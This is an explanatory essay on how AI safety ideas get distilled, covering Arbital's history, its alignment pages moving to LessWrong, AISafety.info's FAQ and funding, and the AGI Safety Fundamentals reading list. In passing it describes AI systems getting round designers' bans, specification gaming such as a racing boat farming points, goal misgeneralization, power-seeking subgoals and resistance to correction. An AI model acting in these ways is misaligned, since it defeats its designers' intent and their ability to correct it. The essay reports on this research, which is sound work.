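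This tailoring could not fix a gap that the writer had not noticed. In comments on the waterfall page, several readers got stuck on the step from odds of 3 : 4 to a probability of 3/7. One objected that 18/24 is 3/4, not 3/7. Another worked out the answer while typing the question. The page, last updated in January 2017, still makes the conversion in one short step. Under Arbital's design, the fix would have been a short page on converting odds, which the path could include for readers who needed it.

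Andreev recalls that lots of people read the guide and loved it. He could not tell whether they liked Arbital's format or just Yudkowsky's writing, and the team does not seem to have compared the guide with the same text on an ordinary web page. A commenter on the postmortem who had start-up experience pointed out that the team could have tested the reading experience with about a week's work on simple, hand-coded pages.

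### Three years of building

Yudkowsky first proposed the project to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked at earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found that basically all of them were dead, and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015 because he was tired of searching for a decent start-up idea. He trusted Yudkowsky's record and thought that, at worst, he would make a tool useful only to Yudkowsky.

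Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. They disagreed about when to involve other people. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from its users. Yudkowsky believed people could not give meaningful feedback until they had used the real product, and that he could bring in users once it was ready. Andreev showed an early version that April to a few people, who said it seemed interesting but perhaps not for them.

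Andreev kept adding features, including a question-and-answer system, though there were no users to test them. Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document explaining how Arbital differed from other projects and why it was necessary. It was still unpublished when Andreev wrote his postmortem.

At the end of 2015 the two opened a private beta for MIRI, but for many months Yudkowsky was the only person there who used it, and others took it up slowly. He used it heavily and had detailed requests. Arbital's *List of Eliezer's current most desired fixes and features* includes a grey X for closing pop-ups on a phone. Andreev often joked that they would build a website only one person in the world could use.

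Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined Arbital around April 2016, and the team focused mainly on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Its welcome page had offered explanations for "everything", but someone crossed out that word and wrote "math" after it.

In its guide for authors, Arbital advised volunteers to explain whatever concept they would be excited to explain, such as why the number *e* is about 2.718. This advice was good for attracting volunteers but unlikely to produce the connected pages that the software needed. Andreev says the team spent far too long trying to make a set of about 30 pages work together just right.

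The team held a writing party and ran a chat channel, where Eric Bruylant helped build a small community. At its height, about a dozen regular users wrote a few pages every week. They enjoyed each other's company and wanted explanations for themselves and their friends.

Andreev thinks the site had between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of them came from Yudkowsky's older essay *Bayes' Theorem*, which tells visitors to read the Arbital guide instead. That is 350 to 1,400 visits a week, compared with about 450 people who opened a typical issue of the Alignment Newsletter in 2019. Unlike the newsletter's readers, though, most of Arbital's had come to learn about probability rather than to follow alignment research.

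In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time the three programmers decided the project was going badly. They relied on Yudkowsky to say which features to build and how, and they often had to wait for him because he wasn't in the office every day. They then took over these decisions and consulted him only occasionally.

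They then gave up on mathematics and moved straight to debate. In the new design, a claim was a page that stated a proposition, and users voted on it by giving a probability or saying how far they agreed. Bloggers could put the same claim in several posts, so everyone could see where people agreed and disagreed.

In December 2016 Andreev and Bruylant, writing as alexei and Eric B, posted a page proposing Arbital as the new home for discussions that had scattered as LessWrong declined. They guessed that LessWrong would eventually close to new material and that Arbital would officially replace it. For the time being they planned a closed beta, letting people in a few at a time.

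Andreev burned out early in 2017 and took a month off. He returned convinced that almost nobody would work for better online debate, even though almost everyone wanted it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue the existing plan and left the company. Andreev's project for the rest of the year was a blogging platform for mathematicians, but from about the summer he was unable to work on it. He eventually began to close the company and hand its software to MIRI.

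Going by these dates, Arbital took nearly five person-years of programming, not counting Yudkowsky's time or the volunteers'. Shah spent 700 to 800 hours running the Alignment Newsletter in its first year, using a spreadsheet and a script.

### Why the writers did not come

Andreev's main explanation is that very few people were willing to write. People were enthusiastic when he described a site for intuitive mathematics, but they imagined reading it rather than writing for it. *By Editor*, an index of Arbital's pages, shows that a few people did most of the writing and editing. Yudkowsky's name appears beside most entries in its alphabetical list of wiki pages. Many of the others carry the name of Nate Soares, also of MIRI, who wrote a guide to logarithms.

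Prospective writers' enthusiasm was poor evidence that they would write. Qiaochu Yuan, whom the team approached for mathematics pages in 2016, said he would think about it but made only a handful of small edits. In a comment on the postmortem, he said he had felt mild social pressure to be enthusiastic. Another commenter thought the team should have asked people to write something before it built the platform. This would have taken little effort, and Andreev could have learned more from a few missed deadlines than from praise.

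Still, people do explain mathematics online without pay. Yuan found it almost too easy and addictive to write for Math StackExchange, a site where users answer each other's questions. The person asking chooses the topic and shows him what they are confused about, and readers quickly vote on his answer or thank him. On Arbital he would have had to choose a topic, imagine a reader and write something like a Wikipedia article, without knowing whether it had helped anyone.

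He also disliked the idea of building a long sequence with other people. If he wrote only a few of its pages, someone else's bad explanation earlier in the sequence might stop readers from understanding them. If he wrote all of it, he would have to keep in mind everything the reader had already seen.

Yudkowsky's own way of working supports Yuan on this, because it involved work that someone answering a single question on Math StackExchange can skip. A guide on Arbital describes how he usually wrote the basic pages first, so that he knew what he had already explained, and often stopped to create an empty page that he could link to and fill in later. He also planned which material to show to readers at different levels of mathematics.

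| | Arbital | Math StackExchange | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic | The writer | The person asking | The writer, often after noticing an error |
| Who the writer has in mind | An imagined reader at a certain level | The person asking | Anyone looking up the subject |
| Typical contribution | A readable page that fits the pages around it | One answer | Anything from a correction to an article |
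| Main social reward | Company in a small group | Quick votes and thanks | Feedback and standing among editors |

Yuan was the kind of writer Arbital needed, and his account explains why he wrote a great deal in one place and almost nothing in the other. However, he is only one person, and he was explaining his behaviour more than a year later. Andreev concluded from Yuan's account that collaborative explanation does not easily work.

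Wikipedia succeeded with anonymous, collaborative writing, and Jan, one of the first organisers of the Czech Wikipedia, offered an explanation in the same discussion. Contrary to common belief, he said, a dedicated community did most of the work rather than random visitors, and its members got feedback, social rewards and the chance to gain responsibility and power. Much of his own early work was on community rules and ways to settle disputes. He had expected every rival to Wikipedia that he followed to fail because it lacked this kind of organisation, and he saw almost no sign of such organisation in Andreev's account.

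Andreev agreed with Jan overall, but replied that Bruylant, who had worked with Wikipedia's community, had spent part of his time on guidelines and the chat channel. Jan's argument explains how a wiki keeps editors better than how it finds them, since ranks and committees would have meant little among a dozen people. Wikipedia also had an easier start in some ways. One early contributor remembered much looser standards for sources, and Andreev noted that an Arbital page had to meet the higher bar of being readable and teaching something.

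Yudkowsky denied that he had ignored writers' motives. He said he had designed a solution from the start, but the team ran out of time before building it. He had also told the others that he did not expect the versions they built to attract many users. Andreev estimated that the team built only about 15% of what the 55-page document described, which partly supports Yudkowsky's account.

Yudkowsky did not say in that discussion what the solution was, so others can't judge whether it would have worked. They could not easily have built it without him either. Oliver Habryka, who had worked at Arbital, said that even people who had had several long conversations with Yudkowsky would soon propose things Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas. Readers would also have had to award the scores for writers, and Arbital had few readers. Yudkowsky's explanation could be right, but if so, the plan was badly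 ordered, because it left out the incentives during the years when the site most needed writers.

Several commenters thought Arbital had hardly tried to attract people. One searched LessWrong for links to Yudkowsky's Arbital pages and found them only on the site's wiki, though another commenter had linked to one in a post. Someone else argued that Yudkowsky could have reached ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing the best pages on Facebook once a month, and that he had probably held back because the product was unfinished.

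The closed beta must have limited the debate version of Arbital, since people could not join freely. It explains less about the mathematics phase, when the team invited writers and approached online forums, and Yudkowsky gave the project some publicity on Facebook. That phase is the better test of whether people would write explanations, and Yuan's account fits it best. Volunteers had to do harder work on Arbital than on the other two sites, and they got less in return. More publicity would probably have attracted a few more people like the dozen regulars, but it would not have made the pages easier to write.

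Andreev's own preferred remedy was to recruit bloggers who already had readers. Another possibility was to pay writers, as AISafety.info later did.

### The alignment pages

Yudkowsky kept writing about alignment while the rest of Arbital changed direction. He wrote about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on subjects relevant to alignment, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), the LessWrong team's announcement of the move.

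Many of these pages name and define an idea that people had been discussing loosely. "Nearest unblocked strategy", for example, is the tendency of a capable system to get round a ban. If its designers forbid one harmful way of reaching a goal, it looks for the next best way, which they may not have thought to forbid.

Another page replaces the vague phrase "smarter than you" with "efficiency". An agent is efficient relative to a person who can never predict a mistake it will make. A companion page uses this definition to discuss whether a corporation is a superintelligence. Readers can apply the same test to any system that people call superintelligent, while a newsletter entry about one paper is harder to apply to other cases.

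Arbital's page on corrigibility, now on LessWrong as *Corrigibility*, shows how careful the definitions could be. It defines a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere when people try to correct it or fix their mistakes in building it. In a stronger version, the AI would actively help, for instance by rebuilding its shutdown button if something destroyed it. The main definition leaves this out because people might not want an AI that actively tries to help them shut it down.

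Researchers still use some of these terms, including "corrigibility" and "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Arbital's pages helped to define and spread them, though some began elsewhere. Other terms did not last, such as "context disaster", Yudkowsky's name for an AI that behaves well in training and badly once it is smarter or in use. In 2025 the LessWrong team had to explain that people now call this "misgeneralization".

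These pages succeeded more in explaining the subject in depth than in reaching readers. One commenter on the postmortem thought they made AI safety more concrete than almost any other resource, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Another admired them but had found the site only by accident.

### Life on LessWrong

By early 2025 nobody could register or log in at Arbital, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong that February. They also rebuilt some of Arbital's features there, including claims, lenses and custom summaries that appear when a reader hovers over a link. Writers can use "redlinks", which are links to pages that do not exist yet, to show readers which ideas still need an explanation.

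Readers can still follow Arbital's old reading paths, but writers cannot make new ones. Instead, the LessWrong team chose about twenty of the best pages and put them in a fixed order by hand, using their own taste and the reactions of paid test readers. They made sure that anyone who started at the top would not miss a major prerequisite. Arbital's founders had spent years trying to automate this work.

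A fixed list is also easier to preserve. One mirror of the old site has the text of the Bayes' rule guide but not the software that ran its questionnaire, so visitors see the markup and the instructions for all the routes one after another.

On Arbital, lenses mainly served readers with different backgrounds, but one reply to the LessWrong announcement presents them as a way to avoid fights over edits. On an ordinary wiki, rewriting a whole page replaces the previous writer's version, and that writer is likely to try to restore it. On LessWrong, a new writer can add a lens and leave the old page alone. Readers can "like" either version, and the more popular one appears first.

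This should make experts more willing to write, since they can keep their own voice and don't have to persuade a committee. It helps less with upkeep, because when a new result makes a page wrong, someone still has to correct the page and possibly each of its lenses. The LessWrong team also set a higher standard for edits to the best imported pages, especially those in a single writer's voice. That protects good writing, but it may discourage people from updating the pages that newcomers are most likely to read.

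The likes don't solve the problem of rewarding writers either, because they change the order of pages but add nothing to the writer's karma. LessWrong had previously let users vote on individual edits to reward good ones, but according to the announcement this "didn't quite work out". That is slight evidence that a scoring system would not have saved Arbital, though LessWrong's voting was surely much simpler than what Yudkowsky had in mind.

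There are some signs that people have read the pages since the move. The post presenting the curated sequence received 208 points on LessWrong, although this is not a count of readers, because experienced users' votes count for more. The likes on individual pages are less informative, because much of the early total came from two people at LessWrong who went through the pages.

There are fewer signs of editing. In the exchange with Gwern, Habryka had suggested that the import might be a natural time for a final push to get people to write wiki-like pages. The history of the Alignment Forum's *Corrigibility* page shows a few tiny changes on 20 February 2025 and two more on 23 March, the larger of which added 119 characters. Together, the edits from those first weeks added about one sentence of text. Corrigibility is one of the best-known ideas in the collection, though other pages may have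 been edited more.

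## How does AISafety.info turn research into answers, and has it lasted?

Arbital depended on volunteers, about a dozen of whom wrote regularly. AISafety.info, a free online FAQ about the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction, also depends on volunteers but has paid some of its writers. It had 280 answers online in October 2023. The site was still running in 2026 and occasionally adding answers, but a public appeal for $40,000 to keep it going had raised less than $400 by May.

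### From YouTube comments to a public FAQ

The project began with the comments under Rob Miles's YouTube videos. A bot called Stampy, on Miles's server on the chat platform Discord, collected the questions viewers left there. Its name is a joke about an imagined AI whose only goal is to acquire postage stamps.

Volunteers from the server later built a website for the answers. They had been working towards it for about three years when they first advertised for paid writers. Meanwhile, they collected more questions through forum threads where people could ask anything about AI safety, including things they feared were stupid, and warned them that the replies might end up in the FAQ. Some people thought a cartoon robot wasn't serious enough for the subject, so the team made a plainer version of the site under another name and later moved it to aisafety.info.

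The team explained its aims in *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, its advertisement for those first paid writers. Most FAQs are either so long that readers can't find their question or so short that they don't answer it. The volunteers wanted a single link that people could send to anyone, whether a sceptic or someone looking for a research job, to lead them to the right material. They also hosted a few pages that needed continual updating, such as an overview of what each organisation in the field was doing.

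### From a question to a published answer

A reader who wants to know about Cartesian frames, a mathematical idea that Shah once covered in a whole issue of his newsletter, can type the phrase into the site's search box. If no published answer appears, they can click "I'm asking something else" to see any drafts, as AISafety.info explained in a June 2023 guide for volunteers. If there is no draft either, they can request an answer, and the question goes into a table for the editors.

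Each question has its own Google Doc. A writer checks that nobody else has recently claimed the question, then registers as its main author and drafts an answer, usually a few paragraphs with links to longer sources. The 2023 guide allowed writers to start from a language model's draft if they labelled it and took responsibility for any made-up claims in it. It warned them not to use such drafts for subjects they didn't know well enough to catch the errors.

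The writer then asks for comments on Discord, where some volunteers have signed up to give feedback. Once the answer has had plenty of feedback and the writer is confident in it, they tag a reviewer, who considers it for the site. Miles was to oversee quality control, according to AISafety.info's 2023 funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*.

An answer can change a great deal between drafts. One unfinished draft is about why anyone should work on AI safety before advanced AI exists. In an early version, the writer opened by suggesting that the choice might be between starting early and ending up dead. The argument relied heavily on the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities carry over to new areas but the methods for keeping it aligned do not. The later version opens with an objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun,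 who compared worrying about AI safety now to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. It then gives six reasons for starting early, such as the time needed to test safety methods and agree on regulation, and a reader who rejects the sharp left turn could still accept most of them.

The same document contains a passage from an FAQ by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, an outline of the argument, and a note that one contributor was unsure whether to keep a point. It opens with a reminder to merge the draft with an answer already on the site. Some drafts will replace or join existing answers, so the number of drafts is a poor guide to how many new answers are coming.

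Drafts also go out of date while awaiting publication. In this one, the writers say that most research on the inner workings of AI uses toy models, and they cite Anthropic's 2023 work on a single-layer model. In 2024, Anthropic applied the same approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, so an editor would now have to correct that point before publishing the draft.

Once an answer is approved, publishing it is mostly automatic. StampyAI's *Stampy UI*, the technical guide to the website's code, describes a program that copies the answers from Google Docs into Coda, an online database. The website fetches the text from there. Each published answer has an edit button that links to the original document, where readers can suggest changes. Editors review these suggestions before they reach the live page, whereas on Wikipedia readers can usually change a page directly.

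The site's description of itself is an example of a later correction. In October 2024, the editors wrote that AISafety.info dealt with dangers caused by AI "failing to do what its human designers and users intended". By June 2026, they had changed this in *What is this site about?* to AI acting in ways that those people did not intend. The new wording is better because the site is concerned with systems that pursue something other than what their designers intended, and the old wording also covered systems that simply break down. The editors also dropped ChatGPT as their example of a present-day system and acknowledged that many smaller risks matter too.

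The AISafety.info team had not finished with the page. In notes below its text, they had planned a companion article on who writes and funds the site. When someone asked about funding at the 2023 launch, the team answered by quoting its funding application.

### How linked questions serve different readers

Every working document lists related questions, which appear beneath the answer when a reader opens it on the site. Each of these questions opens in the same way. The draft on starting early has four, including "Isn't AGI decades away?" and "What is the sharp left turn?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. A sceptic would probably open the AGI question, while someone who already knows the basic case might prefer the one about the sharp left turn.

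Arbital's software was designed to estimate what each reader knew and build a reading path for them. AISafety.info lets readers choose what to read, which is far easier to build and much less fragile, since each answer is useful by itself and a missing page doesn't break a path. But readers can easily open an answer that assumes something they haven't learned. To help, the team added definitions that appear when a reader hovers over a technical term.

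*aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, a list compiled by someone outside the project, sorts the site's questions by subject. Beginners can find out how narrow AI differs from AGI. Sceptics can ask why people couldn't simply turn a misbehaving AI off, or why someone religious should worry about it. Other sections cover decision theory and research organisations, and some answers are for people who want to help by coaching researchers or distributing grants.

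The person who compiled a table of contents for AISafety.info was impressed by how much material the site had, but found its interface better for beginners than for people who wanted to browse freely. The table of contents solved this with a plain list of headings, and the AISafety.info team put a copy on its own site.

### How the site handles disagreement

AISafety.info aims to inform people about the risk of extinction and does not campaign for a particular policy. Its editors try to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general. They say researchers often disagree substantially, and that in those cases the editors try to represent all the major positions.

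Sometimes the disagreement is only about words. In a footnote to AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?*, as it stood in March 2026, the editors explain that people mostly use "AI safety" when discussing existential risk, but that some also apply it to harms from current systems, and some treat it as interchangeable with "AI alignment". Reading this should help newcomers follow researchers who use the same phrase differently.

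Disputes about substance are harder for the editors to handle. Shah signed his opinions and kept them separate from his summaries, and LessWrong's lenses let two writers explain a subject in their own ways. AISafety.info gives one shared answer, so its editors have to decide which positions count as major and how much space to give each. The working documents may show how they decided, but few readers are likely to look there.

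The policy also mainly covers disagreement among people who already work on AI safety. The editors tend to treat doubts about whether the risk is serious as objections to answer. The table of contents has a section for readers who are "not convinced", with questions such as whether a superintelligence would be wise, or whether humans would win through sheer numbers. However, at least one page lists arguments that AI safety might be less important, and the team links to it from AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety*.

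The front page is less balanced than the editorial policy. Longterm Wiki's catalogue entry *AISafety.info* includes the text of the home page from 20 March 2026. Visitors first read that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Anyone who doubts this can click "I need more arguments". The site can do this without advocating any policy, but readers who want to judge the strength of the case against extinction risk will also need other sources.

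In its 2023 application, AISafety.info said that the project might do harm if views common in the AI safety community turned out to be wrong or badly conceived. It also worried that some readers would come away convinced that AI would be very powerful but not that aligning it would be hard, and might reasonably conclude that they should help build it.

### Paying people to distil

The first distillation fellowship offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. The money came from a small funder, Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, after Rick Schwall from the organisation approached the team. Applicants had until 6 March 2023 to write or improve answers on the site as an unpaid trial. The organisers chose people partly for the quality of their writing and partly for how much they had helped others. One of their measures was a score based on the stamps that members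 of the Discord server gave for useful feedback.

The second fellowship ran from 3 July to 2 October 2023 on the same pay, with at least five places. This time the organisers chose fellows mainly through a write-a-thon, a long weekend in June when anyone could write and edit answers. Participants met on Discord and in a virtual office, and one main author had the final say on each article during the event. The best four entrants were to win $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and another serious entrant, picked at random, would get $200. Fellowship applicants also had to rank the people who had helped them most with editing, which gave them a reason to improve each other's articles.

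Unlike Arbital's team, AISafety.info's organisers tested each time they recruited whether people would write. Before they paid anyone, they knew that the person could finish an answer and take criticism. They also got useful drafts from people they did not hire.

The pay was equivalent to $30,000 a year, which was unlikely to attract many established researchers. The organisers presented the work as a way for aspiring researchers to learn alongside others, which raised Olah and Carter's concern that good distillation takes expertise. Reviewers could catch some of the mistakes. The team also invited specialists to advise it by phone on their own subjects, and said in its application that it intended to consult experts more.

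### The soft launch and the cost of an answer

As the second fellowship ended, the team asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to look for problems before sending Miles's much larger YouTube audience to the site. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (October 2023), the team reported 280 live answers and hundreds of drafts. It first asked readers to report factual or logical errors, especially subtle ones, and then important omissions and unclear passages.

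Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, wrote in a comment on the funding application that the site had received about 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days, not counting those from the soft launch. That was well above the 1,500 to 6,000 visits a month implied by Andreev's estimate for Arbital. Kaas cautioned that the figure was a poor guide to the longer term, because the team had been improving the content and had made little effort to draw attention to it. Earlier that year, a team member had given a rougher figure of 20,000 a month across all the site's addresses. Neither figure shows how many people read an answer to the end.

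By then the project had received two grants for its fellowships, about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. The $100,000 total works out to about $360 for each of the 280 live answers, enough to pay a fellow for roughly three working days.

| Answers counted | Number | Grant money per answer |
|---|---|---|
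| All live answers in October 2023 | 280 | About $360 |
| Only the increase since the 132 entries of 2022 | 148 | About $680 |
| Live answers plus an assumed 300 drafts | 580 | About $170 |

None of these figures is a full cost, because the grants did not pay for the time of the volunteers who wrote many answers, reviewed others and built the website. The fellows also spent much of their time improving older answers, which the second row does not count. Nobody knows how many of the 132 entries that Kirchner and colleagues collected in 2022 were still on the site. The number of drafts in the last row is a guess, since the team said only that there were hundreds, and some of them duplicated live answers. The first row is the most useful for planning, if the planner can also find volunteers.

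Readers of the launch post quickly found problems. One, who was not an expert in AI, said that the section for newcomers would mean almost nothing to someone with no knowledge of the subject. The opening sentence described AI systems as "increasingly capable", and the reader asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of. The next sentence predicted superhuman skill without explaining how AI might get it. The reader also found the definitions distracting, because the site underlined terms like AGI every time they appeared, sometimes several times in a paragraph.

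The team agreed that the opening needed more text and more links. It also explained that a page for all audiences is difficult to write because it could leave gaps in its reasoning, grow too long or cover too little. It promised to pass on the complaint about underlining, but pointed out that if the site marked only the first use of a term, readers who skipped that paragraph might not realise the term had a definition.

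A second reader found that closing an answer did not close the questions that had opened beneath it, so the page grew increasingly cluttered. The reader could not tell which question had led to which, and some seemed unrelated to the one above. The team admitted that this was confusing and said it already planned to change how answers opened and closed. It thought the unrelated questions probably came from a button that showed more questions, and asked for examples in case there was a bug.

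Although there were few of them, these criticisms matter because the site was meant to work for people who had never read about the subject. The first reader expected the opening paragraph to lose people who did not understand the fundamentals of AI, and they would then never reach the answers the fellows had spent months improving.

### What happened after 2023

The team eventually rebuilt the introduction. In spring 2025 it began posting a new series of articles on LessWrong, including one on 16 April and another on 28 May. The articles are numbered, and each continues the argument from the previous one. Number 5 argues that AI may pursue goals, number 6 that those goals may not match ours, and number 8 that AI could win a conflict against us. In his LessWrong posts, Steven Kaas tells readers that the most up-to-date version of each article is on AISafety.info.

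A beginner could now follow a fixed argument before exploring the linked questions. The LessWrong team had made much the same choice that February, when it arranged Arbital's best pages by hand. By March 2026 the AISafety.info home page had also gained a link labelled "Wait, AI will do what?" for readers confused by its opening claims. The link seems a sensible response to the reader who had asked "Capable of what?"

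The new articles attracted little attention on LessWrong. The two from April and May 2025 had 10 and 13 points and no comments, although the team had asked for feedback. The project's collection of AI safety memes from July 2024 had 37 points. LessWrong's regular readers hardly need a beginner's introduction, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the articles work for newcomers. But the lack of comments suggests that the team could not count on the forum to find its mistakes.

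The team planned to follow the soft launch with a bigger one, a video on Miles's YouTube channel, once it was confident that the site was ready. This does not seem to have happened as planned. In a later, undated appeal on AISafety.info's donations page, *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, the team listed finishing a video with Miles among its remaining work. That may be a different video, and Miles may have mentioned the site elsewhere, but the team has not announced the full launch it described in 2023.

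It is also unclear whether a third fellowship went ahead. At the soft launch, the team promised an announcement about one soon, and it held another write-a-thon from 6 to 9 October to find candidates. Lightspeed Grants, another funder, had offered $75,000 for an additional fellowship but had not accepted the team's larger request to pay for software developers.

By the time of the appeal, the fellowships had almost certainly stopped, at least on their original scale. The team said it normally spent about $12,000 a month and had cut this to $6,000, with only a skeleton crew left. Five full-time fellows would have cost $12,500 a month in pay alone, more than even the normal budget. The reduced budget would have paid for two, with $1,000 left for everything else.

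The appeal opened with a warning from the team that Stampy was "about to die". The team was committed to finishing the video and an improved version of its chatbot, which tries to generate an answer when no human-written one exists. With more money, the team hoped to write more answers, make short videos, translate articles and run outreach events. It asked for $40,000, which it said would last three or four months. According to AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, the appeal had raised $395 by May 2026, enough for about a day at the usual rate of spending.

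Other donors may have given money privately, so the total does not prove that the project had run out of money. The project also had some administrative help from Ashgro, a US charity that receives donations on its behalf. This arrangement lets the project accept grants open only to registered charities. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the project's coordinator, known as plex, credits the charity with making the site possible by helping the project pay people in different countries and track its budget.

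People were still working on AISafety.info in early 2026. They updated the guide to its code in January, and *Your personalised AI Safety research feed* lists a new answer from 26 February on representation theorems, which show when someone's preferences can be described as maximising an expected value. In March the home page invited visitors to fill in a survey about the project's priorities. The editors also revised the page about the site's purpose sometime between October 2024 and June 2026. These are signs of light maintenance, but they do not show that anyone had checked the whole collection.

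The collection had hardly grown. The team counted 280 live answers at the soft launch and advertised "300+" others in a later series of featured articles. Most of the visible effort after 2023 went into rewriting the introduction and redesigning the site. That was probably a better use of limited time than publishing every draft, since each new answer would also have needed upkeep.

Checking the existing answers would cost between $9,000 and $10,000 a year, less than the project normally spent in a month. This assumes that an editor paid at the fellows' rate would spend two hours a year on each of 300 answers, about as long as the *Shallow review* spent on an entry, for a total of 600 hours. The real cost would be higher, because some answers would need a specialist and others would need rewriting from scratch. Even at twice the estimate, keeping the answers accurate would cost only about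 half of what the team asked for in its appeal.

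## How do course reading lists organise the field, and do they stay current?

People who take a course follow a set reading list in a fixed order, whereas readers of AISafety.info choose their own way from one question to the next. Course participants have to finish each week's reading before they meet in a small group to discuss it. The best-known introductory course in AI alignment began as AGI Safety Fundamentals, and its organisers have since replaced almost the entire reading list.

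### The reading group that newcomers left

Around 2020, a casual reading group in Cambridge, England, met to discuss technical papers on AI safety. Plenty of people wanted to join, but many newcomers could not follow the discussion and left. The experienced members got little out of it because they kept having to explain the same basic ideas.

Newcomers had few better options. Some people advised them to read everything on the Alignment Forum, where a beginner could hardly tell an important post from a half-formed idea. Others told them to talk to researchers, which took up the researchers' time and put off anyone afraid of looking foolish.

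Dewi Erwan noticed the group's problem and started work on a curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. Ngo had already distilled some research as the first person to help Shah write the Alignment Newsletter. They wanted the course to introduce new members of the reading group to the field, and they tested it on a couple of groups in Cambridge. Erwan was preparing a larger local course when the pandemic began, so he took applications online instead. For the second round, 230 people from across the world applied. By late 2021, a single round had about 150 participants and 25 discussion facilitators.

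Some people in the field doubted that anyone needed a course, because they had learned from the original posts and papers and expected serious newcomers to do the same. They may have been right about the most determined readers, but even those readers had to work out what order to read in and could easily miss something important. Other critics feared that the course would draw attention to AGI and inspire people to build it faster. The organisers replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety and that everyone was hearing about AGI anyway after the release of ChatGPT, but this did not satisfy all the critics.

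### How a list of links condenses a field

Although a reading list contains little new explanation, Ngo's served much the same purpose as a distillation, mainly by leaving works out. In the late 2022 version, Ngo assigned 36 different core works over seven weeks. Only ten were from 2022, a year in which Kirchner and colleagues counted more than 400 articles on the Alignment Forum and arXiv.

Ngo also assigned excerpts or shorter versions of many works. He chose one chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and six pages of a paper on the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. For several machine learning papers, he assigned the researchers' blog post instead. He estimated the reading time for each item, and the core readings totalled almost 11 hours over the seven weeks. Participants were to spend about two hours a week on the readings and one exercise.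 With a limit like this, a compiler who adds a reading usually has to remove another, which the editors of a wiki or an FAQ don't have to do.

The course was ordered as an argument, with roughly the first half explaining why advanced AI might be dangerous and the second half covering proposed technical solutions. Ngo wrote a single path for all participants, whereas Arbital's software was supposed to build a different one for each reader. The organisers accommodated different levels of knowledge by grouping people with similar machine learning backgrounds and offering an optional introductory week to those who needed one.

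Each week opened with a few paragraphs on what each reading was for. Like the opinions in Shah's newsletter, these notes warned participants about the limits of the readings. Ngo introduced the week on methods for breaking hard tasks into easier ones by explaining that researchers had tested them less thoroughly than the previous week's methods, but had better reasons to think they would still work on more advanced systems. He also advised the groups not to dwell on a reading about when AGI would arrive, because most of the course did not depend on it.

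Ngo expected most people to find parts of the readings confusing, and left it to the discussion groups to resolve the confusion. Groups of four to six met their facilitator for an hour and a half each week. Explaining the readings this way is interpretive labour in Olah and Carter's sense, but unlike a written explanation, it must be repeated for every group. In early 2022, the organisers paid facilitators $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks, or about $42 to $63 an hour. AISafety.info's distillation fellows earned roughly $15 an hour for writing answers that anyone could read.

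### One week of the 2022 course

The second week of Ngo's 2022 course, on goals and misalignment, had an hour and a half of core reading:

| Reading | What it contributes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues (2020) on "specification gaming" | Designers can reward the wrong thing | 15 min |
| Langosco and colleagues (2022) on "goal misgeneralization" | A system can learn the wrong goal from the right reward | 25 min |
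| Bostrom (2014), one chapter | Very different goals can lead to similar dangerous behaviour | 25 min |
| Ngo (2022), three sections | How these problems could arise in deep learning | 25 min |

Krakovna and colleagues collected cases in which AI systems earned a reward without doing what their designers wanted. In one, a boat in a racing game scored more points by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. Langosco and colleagues described a different kind of failure. They trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

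One of the week's exercises asked why the systems in the first reading had not misgeneralised their goals. The boat did what its designers had rewarded, so the fault was in the reward. The agent in the coin game, by contrast, had a suitable reward but learned to go to the end of the level. Participants who could explain this had understood a distinction that neither reading makes as clearly by itself.

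Ngo added a note explaining that the second failure is possible because a system's motives need not match its reward. The reward function changes how the system behaves during training, but the system does not use that function while it is playing. He compared this to how humans evolved to care directly about things that merely tended to help them pass on their genes.

Bostrom's chapter then explains why a wrong goal could be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that survives and acquires resources, so agents with different goals could all have reason to seek power. In the discussion, participants could look for common subgoals that Bostrom missed, or ask when it is useful to say that a chess program "has the goal" of winning.

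The chess question related to a weakness in the week's readings. In 2021, a former participant told Ngo that the required readings assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had assumed this too, until reading a piece from an earlier version of the course. Ngo agreed that the question mattered and swapped in part of a report by Joe Carlsmith that discusses it. A year later, he had moved the report to the optional readings.

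For most participants, making a reading optional was probably much the same as removing it. Adam Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that in a later round it was rare for more than 20 people to read any one optional item. Some may have read items without ticking them off, but most people clearly saw mainly the core list.

### From Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

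The same team was running the course as BlueDot Impact by the time it recruited for February 2023, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment*. The course was also called AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot later added courses on governance and biosecurity, and eventually moved everything to one website. The team explained in BlueDot Impact's *Course website consolidation* that it wanted to spend its technical effort on better courses rather than on copying changes between sites.

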